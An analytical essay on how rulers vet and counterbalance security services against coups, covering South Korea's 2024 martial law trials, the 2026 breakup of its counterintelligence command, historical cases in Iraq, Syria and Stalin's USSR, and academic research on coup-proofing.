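### Yeo's two convictions

Yeo's first prison sentence was for his part in flying South Korean military drones to Pyongyang in October 2024, two months before martial law. The Seoul Central District Court found in June 2026 that Yoon had ordered the flights to provoke a clash that could serve as a pretext for martial law, and sentenced him to 30 years. Yeo, whose job included warning of outside threats, received 15 years in the same case on charges of benefiting the enemy and abuse of power. *Special counsel seeks 30-year term for ex-president over NK drone incursion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the special counsel asked for 20 years for Yeo on appeal in October.

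The first trial in the insurrection case ended on 21 September 2026, when the same court sentenced Yeo to 18 years in prison, the heaviest of five sentences for senior commanders, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for 30 years. The others sentenced were the former heads of the Capital Defense Command (15 years), the Defense Intelligence Command (12) and the Special Warfare Command (9), and the former army chief of staff (10), who had served as martial law commander. The judges found Yeo guilty of trying to arrest politicians, including Lee Jae Myung, then opposition leader and now president. They also found that Yeo had known the purpose of martial law was illegal, because he had met Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun before the declaration.

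Yeo says he opposed martial law. The dispute is partly about a note he typed into his phone about a month before the declaration, recording the "common opinion" of four people identified only by initials. The special counsel reads it as an agreement among commanders to take part. 김 (2026), in *여인형 "메모에 'ㅈ'은 노상원 아닌 강호필…다 계엄 반대"*, reports Yeo's testimony of 7 September that the four were the heads of the Ground Operations, Special Warfare, Capital Defense and Counterintelligence commands, and that their common opinion was against martial law. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle much, since Yeo could have opposed the plan in November and still carried it out in December.

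The Supreme Court's ruling of 19 November, in the case of a former prime minister, may matter more to Yeo because it narrowed the crime of insurrection. A defendant must have been aware that the constitutional order might be undermined and willing to accept that result. The trial court's finding about Yeo's meetings covers the first requirement. If he sent out arrest teams that night knowing what they were for, that is strong evidence on the second.

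Prosecutors have had less success proving intent against lower-ranking officers. On 30 October the Seoul court acquitted six former military officials charged with sending troops to the Assembly, the election commission and a polling organisation. It did so because prosecutors had not proved that the officials intended to subvert the constitution, not because it found that the troops were never sent. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that the two former generals in the title were acquitted on the same ground.

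### The alleged list of generals

Prosecutors separately indicted Yeo on 14 August 2026 for abuse of power and obstructing the exercise of rights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*. They allege that before martial law he had subordinates at the command compile a list of senior officers with connections to figures in what is now the ruling camp, and used it to disadvantage those officers in personnel decisions. The court held a preparatory hearing on 10 September, and no verdict had been reported by early December.

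The case began when investigators searching the command for evidence about martial law found documents that looked like a blacklist. On 29 May 2025 the Corruption Investigation Office, which handles cases against high officials, raided the command's Personnel Security Office and server room and seized documents including promotion and appointment reports on generals. Asia Business Daily's *CIO Investigates Allegations of Counterintelligence Command Compiling Generals' Political Inclinations* reports that several command officials told the investigators the list had existed since Yeo took over.

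The documents reportedly recorded generals' home towns, political leanings and ties to the Democratic Party, then in opposition. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Special Prosecutor Extends Investigation Period for Final Time* describes allegations that staff used this material in reports to the presidential office. A former director of the army's legal office, who was reportedly on the list, filed a complaint in February 2026.

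Prosecutors in Yoon's appeal argue that a document on generals, which the Personnel Security Office prepared between March and September 2024, was part of the preparation for martial law. They say Yeo told the head of the office to assume that the commanders who later led the operation, including Yeo, would keep their posts. They also say that generals who opposed martial law lost promotions. Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026) reports that Yeo refused to testify about the details because of his own trial, but said that Shin Won-sik, defence minister until September 2024, had ordered the document. Shin denies it.

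Yeo also pointed out that the document listed General Kang Ho-pil as a candidate for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, even though it recorded that Kang had spoken of retiring because he opposed martial law. This is a fair objection to the claim that the document served to weed out opponents, but it does not answer the abuse-of-power charge, since a list can punish officers for their party connections without having anything to do with martial law. Kang is also an awkward example because the same prosecutors have indicted him for helping to carry out martial law after Yoon declared it, though he may have done so despite his earlier objections.

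Two further accusations concern people who could have got in the way. Prosecutors say that in November 2023 Yeo arranged for the Presidential Security Service, then headed by Kim Yong-hyun, to receive information on 59 people connected with the Personnel Security Office, including their places of origin. These people screened the generals. In October 2024 he allegedly ordered background checks on about 25 military judges to find out their inclinations. Military courts can try civilians for some offences under martial law, so the checks would have been useful to anyone planning it, though a command could also have collected such information out of habit.

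If a court accepts the charge, the command under Yeo was a captured vetting body, though its list may have been of limited use in a self-coup. A general's home town and party friends might show that he would vote against Yoon, but they would not necessarily show whether his soldiers would drag lawmakers out of a chamber. Few of the soldiers seemed eager to do so on the night.

### Who received the command's functions

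President Lee had campaigned on a promise to reform the command, and a civilian-led advisory committee published its proposals on 8 January 2026. That month a change to the Military Court Act moved investigations of insurrection and treason from the command to the military police. On 10 June the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced a plan close to the committee's, and presidential decrees followed in July. The command ceased to exist on 31 July, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘방첩사 해체 후’ 국방방첩본부 등 3개 조직 출범* and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Republic of Korea Has Completed the Reorganization of Its Military Counterintelligence* (2026), though the Korea Herald gives the date as 30 July. The new bodies held their opening ceremonies on 3 August.

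| Function of the old command | Where it went | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on spies, terrorism and the defence industry; cybersecurity | Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters | 1,500 |
| Security inspections of corps and larger units; inquiries into security breaches; delegated background checks | Defense Security Support Group | 200 |
| Criminal investigation of espionage and leaks; joint investigations under martial law | The defence ministry's Investigation Headquarters | 200 |
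| Monitoring of service members, intelligence on personnel, gathering of opinions about officers | Abolished | none |

About 460 more officers and other career personnel returned to the army, navy, air force and marines. About 600 conscripts will leave as their service ends, and nobody will replace them.

The Korea Herald illustrates the division with a leak of defence technology. The Counterintelligence Headquarters might notice that a defence firm's employee was meeting a suspected foreign agent. The Security Support Group would work out how the employee obtained protected information, and the Investigation Headquarters would search his home and bring the case. Yeo's command could previously have done all of this.

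The ministry abolished intelligence on personnel, the change that most directly targeted the command's hold over other officers. It also stopped the collection of reports about misconduct unrelated to counterintelligence, which had given the command a reason to keep files on nearly anyone, since most officers have broken some rule. For generals, the advisory committee had proposed a limited replacement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dissolution of Defense Counterintelligence Command That Led 12·3 Martial Law*. A security body would gather only basic data to support their vetting, under the direction of the ministry's inspector general.

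The plan set up several outside checks on the new Counterintelligence Headquarters. A senior audit official from outside the military would head its inspection office, acting as an inspector general, and a compliance committee of civilian experts would answer directly to the minister. The ministry would also report regularly to the National Assembly on the guidelines for counterintelligence work. Herald Business adds that a new ministry unit would supervise the intelligence and security agencies, and that the government would seek a law defining what counterintelligence staff may do and the penalties for breaking it.

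The ministry promised to exclude anyone involved in martial law from the new bodies and to choose the rest by rigorous vetting. The advisory committee had suggested considering a civilian leader, but the first head of the Counterintelligence Headquarters is Major General Pyun Moo-sam, who had been acting commander of the old command and oversaw its closure.

### Will it work?

백's article gives the most specific reasons to doubt that screening by reputation has ended. The decree for the Security Support Group includes the background checks that the NIS delegates, which still include inquiries at a person's workplace. An investigator who asks a colonel's colleagues about his reliability is doing nearly the same thing that the ministry abolished. The decree for the Counterintelligence Headquarters allows its staff to collect information on people who act against national security, a phrase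 that a willing official can interpret broadly. The ministry had said it would destroy the files on reservists, but in October it still had them.

This information came from the office of Kang Sun-young, a lawmaker who had signed the People Power Party's statement against the dissolution. She has a motive to make the reform look careless, but anyone can check the wording of the decrees. According to the article, the headquarters' new staff also lack the legal status that let the old command's investigators look into civilians suspected of breaching military secrecy. They could therefore be accused of illegal surveillance if they follow a lead to a civilian, or of neglecting their duty if they drop it.

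A larger problem is that the defence minister controls all three bodies. A ministry official told the Korea Herald anonymously that, without effective checks on how the minister directs them and combines their information, the change "may disperse functions without fully dispersing control". The division would have made things harder for Chun, who needed the wiretaps, the informers and the investigation in one agency. It would have been a weaker obstacle in 2024, when Yeo's superiors, the defence minister and the president, were part of the plan. A minister in Kim Yong-hyun's position could now give three orders instead of one. He would need all three chiefs to agree, which is some protection, but he may have helped choose them.

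The compliance committee, one of the outside checks, reports to the same minister. Parliament, the other, does not, and has at least begun its scrutiny. *2026년 국회 정보위원회 국정감사* (정, 2026) has photographs of the intelligence committee's audit session at the Counterintelligence Headquarters on 30 October, attended by members of the governing and opposition parties. What the members learned is not public.

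The risk of a rival centre of power may now lie with the Investigation Headquarters. It handles insurrection and treason cases as well as espionage, and it has taken over joint investigations under martial law, the role that gave Chun his authority over the police and the KCIA in 1979. It has no network of informers in the units, so a future chief would start with less than Chun had. Its present head, Brigadier General Park Jeong-hun, is an unusually reassuring choice because he has resisted pressure before. As a marine colonel in 2023 he was prosecuted for refusing to hold back a case about a marine's death, and a court acquitted him. His successors may be more willing to comply with such orders.

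The headquarters has set up an office to review the fairness of investigations and plans to appoint an outside official to head its audit office. 오 (2026), in *국방부 "군사경찰 수사 지휘도 서면으로"…군 수사 투명성 강화*, reports that the ministry also wants orders to military police investigators to be in writing, which would make it harder to give an order and later claim not to remember it. The ministry is also considering whether to bring the separate services' investigators and prosecutors under its own control. It has commissioned a study, due in December 2026, of how to check the power this would concentrate.

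Opponents of the reform think it weakens counterintelligence. The eleven lawmakers called it an act of "self-harm" to national security. They argued that the American, Russian and Israeli services combine these functions, and that if the command's vetting was illegal, the government should have prosecuted people instead of closing the command. Hong Hyun-ik, who led the advisory committee's work on the command, said that counterintelligence agencies in most advanced countries have no powers of investigation. Both sides can cite examples, since Britain's MI5 cannot arrest anyone, while the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service hunts spies and also investigates ordinary crimes.

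The practical worry about handovers is more persuasive. Counterintelligence cases often start from fragments of information that would not justify a criminal inquiry. If the headquarters passes a case on too early, a search may alert the suspect, and if it waits, he may destroy the evidence. The ministry has promised guidelines and a consultative body to deal with this. The Ukrainian service, which is not involved in the dispute in Seoul, expects the reform to change how South Korea's counterintelligence works without weakening it.

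The Security Support Group had a poor start. Herald Business' *New defense security unit launches without a commander, raising security gap fears* reports that it opened with a deputy in charge and that most of its 200 or so staff came from the old command. The article also cites an audit showing that the number of service members who broke security rules rose from 492 in 2020 to 1,744 in 2024. The old command was still responsible for military security during that period, so the increase is a poor argument for having kept it.

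Under the new rules, the group's specialists will return to ordinary units after two or three years, whereas the old command could keep its specialists in security work for much longer. Herald Business sees a loss of expertise, and it is probably right. A screener who expects to serve under the officers he is checking may also go easy on them. But he will have less time to build up private files and favours, and officers who want promotion will have less reason to fear him once he has gone.

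Like the 2018 reform, the new arrangement depends on presidential decrees, which is a weakness. The law on counterintelligence staff that the ministry promised in June would be harder to undo. Without it, a president who wants reports on his generals' friends and home towns can restore the abolished work by amending a decree.

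## Setting several screening bodies to watch one another

Rulers who fear their own screeners have tended to give several bodies the same job, so that an officer who has won over one still has to worry about the others. South Korea's 2026 reform instead gave each new body a different job.

### How a rival changes a chief's choice

Suppose a colonel near the capital starts sounding out friends about removing the president, and an informer for military counterintelligence hears of it. If that service does all the screening in the army, its chief alone decides whether the president finds out. If a party security office also has an informer in the brigade and a civilian service is tapping the colonel's telephone, the chief has to assume that one of them may report the plot first and add that counterintelligence had known for weeks.

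Screening services can check one another only if their remits overlap, so that more than one has reason to investigate the same officer. Each service must also be able to report directly to the ruler, and its chief must have something to gain by doing so, usually a share of a rival's budget, staff and jurisdiction. Deputies can gain too, since one who brings down his own chief may inherit the office, as Beria did from Yezhov.

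Quinlivan's comparison with a market, in which many sellers of security compete for one buyer, is limited because a ruler can't test a report the way a buyer of bread can taste the bread. If he reads that all is quiet in the army, he has no direct way to check. With two services he can at least compare their reports. If they differ, he knows that one of them has missed, hidden or invented something, though he still has to work out which.

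Competition can also make loyalty much cheaper. In the earlier example of a vetting chief who learns of a plot by some generals, silence was worth 15 + w/2 to him, where w is his pay, and the ruler had to pay him at least 30 to make him report it. Now add a rival service with a one-in-five chance of telling the ruler both about the plot and about the chief's silence, after which the chief loses his job and suffers a penalty of 50. Silence is now worth

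0.8 × (15 + w/2) − 0.2 × 50 = 2 + 0.4w

and he reports the plot if his pay is above about 3.3. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure the figure is about 15.5. The rival can therefore miss most plots and still save the ruler a lot of money. But it has to be willing to report what it finds. If the two chiefs agree to keep quiet, the chance of exposure falls to zero and the price goes back to 30.

### Iraq after 1973

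After Kzar's attempt, the regime gave overlapping functions to more agencies and, according to Quinlivan, kept reshuffling them as circumstances changed. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, lists four main internal agencies under Saddam Hussein: the General Security Directorate, the Directorate of Military Intelligence, the General Directorate of Intelligence and the Special Security Organization. No authority below Saddam coordinated them. An agency chief could not easily find out what the others had told Saddam, which was presumably part of the purpose.

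The agencies offered rapid promotion, high pay and privileges, which attracted ambitious people who were not squeamish. The leadership also gave posts there to young sons it considered too precious to send to the front. Informers worked inside the groups the regime depended on most as well as among its enemies. Quinlivan adds that the services' crimes tied them to the regime, because people who had tortured prisoners could not easily change sides. A journalist reported that none of the defenders survived when Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards.

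Shared guilt probably protects a ruler better against a revolution than against a coup, since a general who seized power might well share the guilt.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the regime added another layer to its armed forces. It reshuffled personnel from the surviving Republican Guard divisions and picked the most reliable for a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting the leadership from the ordinary Guard.

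Saddam survived two disastrous wars without losing power to a coup, and only the American-led invasion of 2003 removed him. The rival agencies probably helped. But he also had oil money, carried out repeated purges and put men from his own tribe in the important posts, so his survival doesn't show how much the agencies contributed.

### Syria and the stand-off of 1984

Quinlivan reproduces a list of nine Syrian security agencies under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Three were civilian, four military, and two belonged to the parallel military. General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence could each work at home and abroad, regardless of their names. Political Security had separate branches for parties and students, and the Baath Party had its own security bureau.

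Assad dealt with his subordinates mainly by telephoning them. His biographer Patrick Seale, whom Quinlivan quotes, wrote that "perhaps no more than three or four security chiefs" had the right to ring him. A ruler who makes the calls can ask two chiefs the same question in one evening without either knowing what the other said, but this method depends on his being well enough to make the calls.

In late 1983 Assad fell seriously ill, and many people expected him to die. During his long convalescence he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that were by then the largest force in Damascus and received the newest tanks and missiles first. Assad had created the companies as his first counterweight to an army that had repeatedly staged coups.

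Hafez al-Assad reportedly ordered other units to the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard. They included the Special Forces under Ali Haydar and part of the 3rd Armoured Division, a regular formation whose commander was close to the president. The Special Forces and the Guard deployed in the city on the night of 26 February 1984. A standoff with the forces of his brother Rifaat lasted nearly five weeks, until Rifaat ordered his brigades to move into Damascus in force on 30 March. The confrontation ended when the brothers met in person and Rifaat accepted Hafez's authority.

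Rifaat had also been losing soldiers. Many of his men were Alawites, the Assads' own religious minority, and some followed the Murshidiyya, a group within it. During the stand-off the Murshidiyya's sheikhs reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rulers recruit from a trusted community because its members are supposed to have ties that an ambitious commander can't buy. Here those ties worked against Rifaat, although they bound the soldiers to the sheikhs and not directly to the president.

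At the end of May Assad put Rifaat and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow. He let the others return, and Rifaat went on to a comfortable exile in Geneva. Assad reduced the Defense Companies to an ordinary army division on standard pay and moved some of their soldiers, probably the reliable Alawites, into the Special Forces and the Republican Guard. He kept several rival forces and weakened only the one that had nearly become too strong.

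The stand-off is good evidence that armed counterweights can stop a quick seizure of power, even when one of the counterweights is attempting it. It is much weaker evidence about screening. In Quinlivan's account, Assad came to suspect his brother on his own, and tanks, soldiers and sheikhs then stopped the attempt. The Defense Companies also had their own intelligence branch, so they could do some of the watching themselves.

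### Who has to approve a candidate

When several bodies vet the same candidate, the ruler must decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three bodies judge independently, and each passes a loyal candidate with probability 0.9 and a plotter with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, a loyal candidate gets through with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a plotter with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two approvals are enough, a loyal candidate passes with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97%, and a plotter with probability 10%. If one approval is enough, a candidate fails only when all three bodies reject him, so 99.9% of loyal candidates and 49% of plotters pass.

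The last two columns of the table show what happens when one of the three bodies is captured, meaning that it always passes its own plotters and can reject anyone else.

| Approvals needed | Loyal candidate passes, all bodies honest | Plotter passes, all bodies honest | Captured body's own plotter passes | Loyal candidate passes against the captured body's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 4% | 0% |
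| Two of three | 97% | 10% | 36% | 81% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 49% | 100% | 99% |

If each round of screening has 1,000 candidates, 20 of them plotters, requiring all three approvals wrongly rejects about 266 loyal people per round and lets a plotter through roughly once every six rounds. Requiring only two approvals rejects about 27 loyal people and lets two plotters through per round. A ruler might well accept the loss of loyal candidates under the three-approval rule when filling a few commands near the palace, but he could hardly staff a whole army that way.

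Unanimity keeps a captured body's plotters out better than the other rules, but it gives that body a veto over everyone else. A body that rejects every outsider can leave a brigade without a commander for months. At some point the ruler will overrule it, appoint someone without clearance, or ask the three chiefs to settle the matter among themselves. If he leaves it to the chiefs, one may agree to clear another's friend in return for the same favour. Requiring two approvals instead of three removes the veto, and 81% of the loyal candidates whom the captured body opposes then pass, but so do more than a third of its plotters.

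If one faction captures two of the three bodies, the two-approval rule gives no protection, because the faction can pass all its own people and reject everyone else. Under unanimity, the remaining honest body would still stop 80% of the faction's plotters, but the faction could reject anyone it disliked, as it could with only one captured body.

These figures depend heavily on the three judgements being independent. If all three bodies rely on the same party file half the time, and so reach the same verdict, a plotter's chance of getting past all three rises from 0.8% to 10.4% (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%). That is about what it would be if only two of three independent approvals were needed. A ruler may not realise that the three verdicts rest on a single source. He would do better to ask each service where its information came from and to give the services separate informers, but that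 costs money, and the services may resist because their value to him depends on their sources.

### What the statistics count

Researchers have studied in some detail whether rival security bodies protect rulers from coups, but most of their data count armed forces, not vetting bodies. The data therefore give mostly indirect evidence of how often a second screener has saved a ruler. A rival army can stop a coup by shooting at the plotters, while a rival screener would have to find the plot first or keep the plotters out of the posts they need.

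De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on countries' security forces over time with case studies of sixteen coup attempts. Attempts were less likely to succeed where the ruler had counterbalanced the army with other forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, mainly because members of those forces had a reason to resist. They can expect a new regime to disband or demote them. Counterbalancing may also make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but the case studies gave that explanation less support.

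Counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts, however, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her later book on the subject, De Bruin (2021) explains that a rival force can cause resentment in the army. Her data cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 sources, from government documents to plotters' memoirs. They record who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed, which shows whether it could have fought the army. Many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so they could not show whether others had done the same and fallen.

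The two effects work in opposite directions, so a ruler would need to know the size of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2%. A new force doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year and permanently cuts the chance of success to 35%. His risk is then 2.8% in the first year and 1.4% in each later year. Over two years he is slightly worse off than without the force, and from the third year he is ahead. A ruler who expects a coup soon should therefore be wary of creating a new force. The calculation also omits the harm done by failed attempts, and De Bruin finds that a coup is more likely to escalate into civil war when an armed counterweight is there to fight it.

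The result most relevant to screening is the finding in De Bruin's book, reported in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, that new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An army may find a new intelligence service especially alarming because it threatens individual officers through their promotions and their secrets. But rulers who already expect a coup may also be the most likely to found an intelligence service, and the reviewer notes that De Bruin acknowledges she can't rule out this kind of explanation for her results.

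Choulis's doctoral thesis, *The Shield & Sword of the State* (2021), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that autocracies with secret police are less likely to experience coup attempts. Choulis argues that secret police act earlier than paramilitaries, using espionage to disrupt a plot while officers are still planning it, and that they cut the ties between officers and civilian dissidents.

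The two results may be compatible. De Bruin's result covers the year after a ruler creates a service, while Choulis's concerns having one at all, so a service could provoke officers when it is new and deter them once its informers are in place. Secret police may also deter coups less than they appear to. Mehrl and colleagues found signs that rulers avoid founding them when a threat is acute, so the regimes that have them may have been safer to begin with. Neither result shows whether two services that watch each other do better than one.

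Adding more armed forces may reduce the risk of a coup only up to a point. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, used data for 1975 to 1999 and found a U-shaped relationship between military division and coup attempts. The risk of an attempt fell as the military became more divided, was lowest at about two equally strong organisations, and then may have risen. They expected the same pattern for the success of coups but did not find strong support for it.

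Researchers often express such divisions as an effective number of organisations, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each organisation's share of total strength. Two equal forces give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²), or 2. A force with 90% of the strength and a palace guard with 10% give only about 1.2, so the guard barely changes the figure. An office of 200 vetting officers has no visible effect on it, even though they can end any general's career.

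According to Hwalmin Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024), Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their success, but found that the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both. Jin concludes that findings vary with the type of force, the data used and the stage of the coup. He proposes an index for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005 that combines several signs of coup-proofing, including counterweights, purges and civilian control of cabinet posts. The data determine the weight of each sign through a statistical model used in exam scoring, which infers a student's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. However, a ruler could score high on the index without having any two services that check the same officer.

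Counterbalancing of any kind may also matter less than a country's economic and political conditions. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 suggested causes of coups on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million versions of their statistical model to see which results held up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were particularly conducive to coups. Jerg Gutmann, who worked on that study, wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that his research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups".

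Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines coups from 1950 to 2013 in the Middle East and North Africa, the region where rival services have been most common. The number of coups fell over the period, but an individual ruler's risk of falling to one stayed constant during his time in office, even in regimes with elaborate defences. Plotters struck either soon after a change of power or after very long periods of rule, when the ruler had become a lame duck, and were more likely to succeed if the central military leadership supported them. Albrecht argues that coup-proofing ends the cycle in which one coup follows another and gives a ruler more time, but does not make him safe.

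Screening might help explain this timing, although Albrecht's data don't test that explanation. A new ruler inherits services staffed by his predecessor and can't yet tell which reports to believe. A long-serving ruler has services that know him well, but their chiefs are starting to think about who will succeed him.

### What rivals don't tell each other

Greitens argues that rulers face a "coercive dilemma". Services that protect against a coup should be fragmented and exclusive, recruiting from a narrow, trusted part of society. Services that protect against popular unrest should be unitary and recruit widely enough to have contacts everywhere. A ruler has to decide which danger he fears more, and she argues that his choice affects how he treats the population. Fragmented, exclusive services know less about ordinary citizens, so they can't pick out the organisers of a protest before it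 starts. Their officers also have reasons to use more violence, because they have few ties to the people they police and are competing for favour.

Dividing screening among rival services can leave each with too little information to recognise a plot. Suppose a plot leaves three clues, such as a secret meeting, an odd loan and a forged travel order, and someone has to see all three to recognise it. A single service that collects them all will find the plot. If each clue instead goes at random to one of three services that never share information, one service will receive all three only one time in nine. The services could share their clues, but a chief who does so lets a rival take the credit.

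Under military rule, 18 people were killed each year in Brazil and 1,280 in Argentina. Greitens uses these figures to show how much repression differs between dictatorships, but they don't by themselves show that fragmentation causes the difference. Her main evidence comes from the Philippines, Taiwan and South Korea, with shorter studies of Iraq, East Germany and Chile. Violence fell after the regimes' early years in Taiwan and Chile, which moved to unitary systems in 1955 and 1977 respectively. Violence grew in the Philippines, which had at least five overlapping agencies.

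Taiwan's security services were also far larger. Greitens calculates that they had one member for every 132 people, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos. Services with eight times as many staff relative to the population should know more about it however their ruler organises them, so it is hard to credit unity alone for Taiwan's better intelligence.

*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) praises Greitens's book but questions how stark the choice it describes is. Risa Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak avoided coups in Egypt for three decades through a bargain with the army, without fragmenting his security services. Several communist regimes in Eastern Europe avoided them with a centralised apparatus, close monitoring by the party and a professional army. If such methods work, rulers will not feel threatened by a coup,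 and a researcher may classify them as never having had the problem. Joseph Wright adds that the services themselves react when a ruler tries to constrain them, and that almost all the dictatorships Greitens studies ended peacefully in democracy, unlike most dictatorships.

Brooks sees hints of the same process in Syria in 2011. Security officers in the town of Dara'a brutally mistreated several teenagers over fairly mild anti-regime graffiti, which helped set off an unexpected uprising. Hafez al-Assad's system of rival services had by then protected his family from coups for decades, but its officers apparently had little sense of what would enrage a provincial town, or little reason to care.

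A ruler's ignorance of popular unrest can also lead to a coup, because mass protests like those in Khartoum in 2019 give generals both an opportunity and an excuse to seize power.

### How rival screeners fail

A second service may expose the first or join it. Two Iraqi services reported on Kzar, and in Syria the Special Forces and the Republican Guard stood up to Rifaat. In Sudan, however, the heads of the army, the police and the Rapid Support Forces all joined Gosh. De Bruin's explanation for why soldiers resist coups probably applies to their chiefs too. A rival has reason to report the plot if he expects to lose his post under the new ruler, but not if the plotters can offer him a seat on the council. Members of a pact also have to trust one another, since whoever informs first may get the others' posts. A ruler can make pacts harder by rewarding the first informer generously and by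 never letting a chief fall so far out of favour that he has nothing left to lose.

**False denunciation.** Generous rewards also encourage invented reports. Suppose a chief plots in two years out of every hundred. A rival reports him in 80% of those years and falsely accuses him in 10% of the others. Over a century the ruler will hear 1.6 true accusations and 9.8 false ones, so only about one in seven is true. If he dismisses every accused chief, he will remove about six loyal ones for each plotter, and the survivors will conclude that loyalty doesn't protect them. If he ignores the accusations, the money he spends on rewards is wasted.

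A third service helps if its judgement is independent. When two rivals with the same record both accuse the chief in the same year, the accusation is true about 57% of the time. The ruler could also punish false accusers, but people with genuine suspicions would then wait for proof, and the plot may be under way by the time they have it. Even a true report can harm the person who makes it. Kang Chang-sung had to change posts soon after he uncovered Chun's fraternity, and other officers who knew something about Chun probably concluded that reporting it was risky.

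A chief can defeat the system without lying, by passing on a rival's small offences and withholding the serious one until it is worth most to him or until he sees which side is winning. A ruler who hears only about the small offences may make the mistake that Iraq's leaders made with Kzar, whose unauthorised operations they took for mere insubordination.

A ruler who is tired of contradictory reports will be tempted to appoint somebody to reconcile them. That coordinator then decides which version the ruler sees, so the ruler again depends on a single source. This happened in Peru, where Fujimori still had several agencies but depended on the SIN for information after a decree put it above the other services.

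South Korea shows how quickly one of these bodies can gain control over another without any decree. Greitens lists four that watched one another under Park with no coordinating authority: the KCIA, the Army Security Command, the Presidential Security Service and the Capital Garrison Command. This kept any one chief from taking over while Park lived. After his murder, Chun's security command took control of its main competitor, and Greitens classifies the apparatus under Chun as unitary, led by that command.

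The period just after a failed coup may be the best time to divide the services, as Iraq did after Kzar's attempt, because the people most likely to object are dead, in prison or anxious to look loyal. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators fragment their forces without provoking the army, and starts from research suggesting that the timing of coup-proofing is essential to its success. Albrecht finds that coup attempts cluster just after changes of power, which suggests that a new ruler who sets up rival services in his first months is choosing a dangerous time.

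Rival services that all answer to the ruler also don't protect against the ruler himself. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups. A president planning a self-coup doesn't fear that one of his services will tell him about another's part in it. When Yeo asked South Korea's civilian intelligence service to help him find politicians to arrest, its deputy director would have gained nothing by reporting him up the usual chain of command, because it ended with Yoon.

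## Who checks the screeners: purges, party organs, appeals and courts

A ruler who sets several services to watch one another still needs somebody to judge their reports, and that person may need watching too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needed another guard, a state would need an endless supply of them, which is impossible.

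Hurwicz suggested arranging guards in a ring. One guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He said this works if being watched makes each guard behave truthfully.

It is also hard to corrupt only some of the guards in a ring. If two of the three conspire, the third is watching one of them, so a plot is safe only when all three join it. But the honest guard has to detect the plot. If the first guard steals and the second doesn't report it, the third will find out only if he can check the treasure himself. If he would discover the theft 30% of the time, the thieves get away with it the other 70%. He also needs the power to act, or somebody to tell. Vetting services are difficult to fit into such a ring because they keep their files from one another, and in most autocracies the only person to tell is the ruler.

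Hurwicz also argued that where officials depend on free elections, voters can act as the top guardians, since they can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. He believed in "intervenors", people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to discourage it in others. Good societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. But to find such people, a state has to screen for them, which is the task it started with. His last answer was self-interest, and his example was officials who ran a sting operation against bribe-takers in an agency, probably because it helped their own careers.

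### Purge and replacement

Stalin used the same kind of ambition to control his secret police. Genrikh Yagoda ran the NKVD from 1934 and staged trials of Stalin's old party rivals. But Thomson writes that Yagoda and his agency had enough authority and autonomy to make Stalin doubt them. In September 1936 Stalin moved him to the communications ministry, where he commanded no police. The regime arrested him the following spring and shot him in 1938.

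Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, had supervised the police on the party's behalf. He purged Yagoda's officers and led the NKVD through the worst of the Great Terror. In April 1938 Stalin also put him in charge of the water transport ministry, and in August he made Lavrentii Beria his deputy. Beria began replacing Yezhov's men and took over the service in November. Stalin claimed that Yezhov had planned to assassinate him, but historians have found no good evidence of this. Yezhov was executed in 1940.

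A deputy who wants his chief's job is well placed to find out what the chief is hiding, and a new chief has good reason to expose his predecessor's friends. But a deputy, like a rival service, can gain from false accusations. The fate of each chief also frightened the officers below him. In June 1938 Genrikh Lyushkov, who headed the NKVD in the Soviet Far East and expected arrest, crossed into Japanese-controlled Manchuria and told the Japanese what he knew. In November the NKVD chief in Ukraine, Aleksandr Uspensky, left a false suicide note and hid for five months. The method also depended on Stalin, and after his death nobody could safely dismiss Beria.

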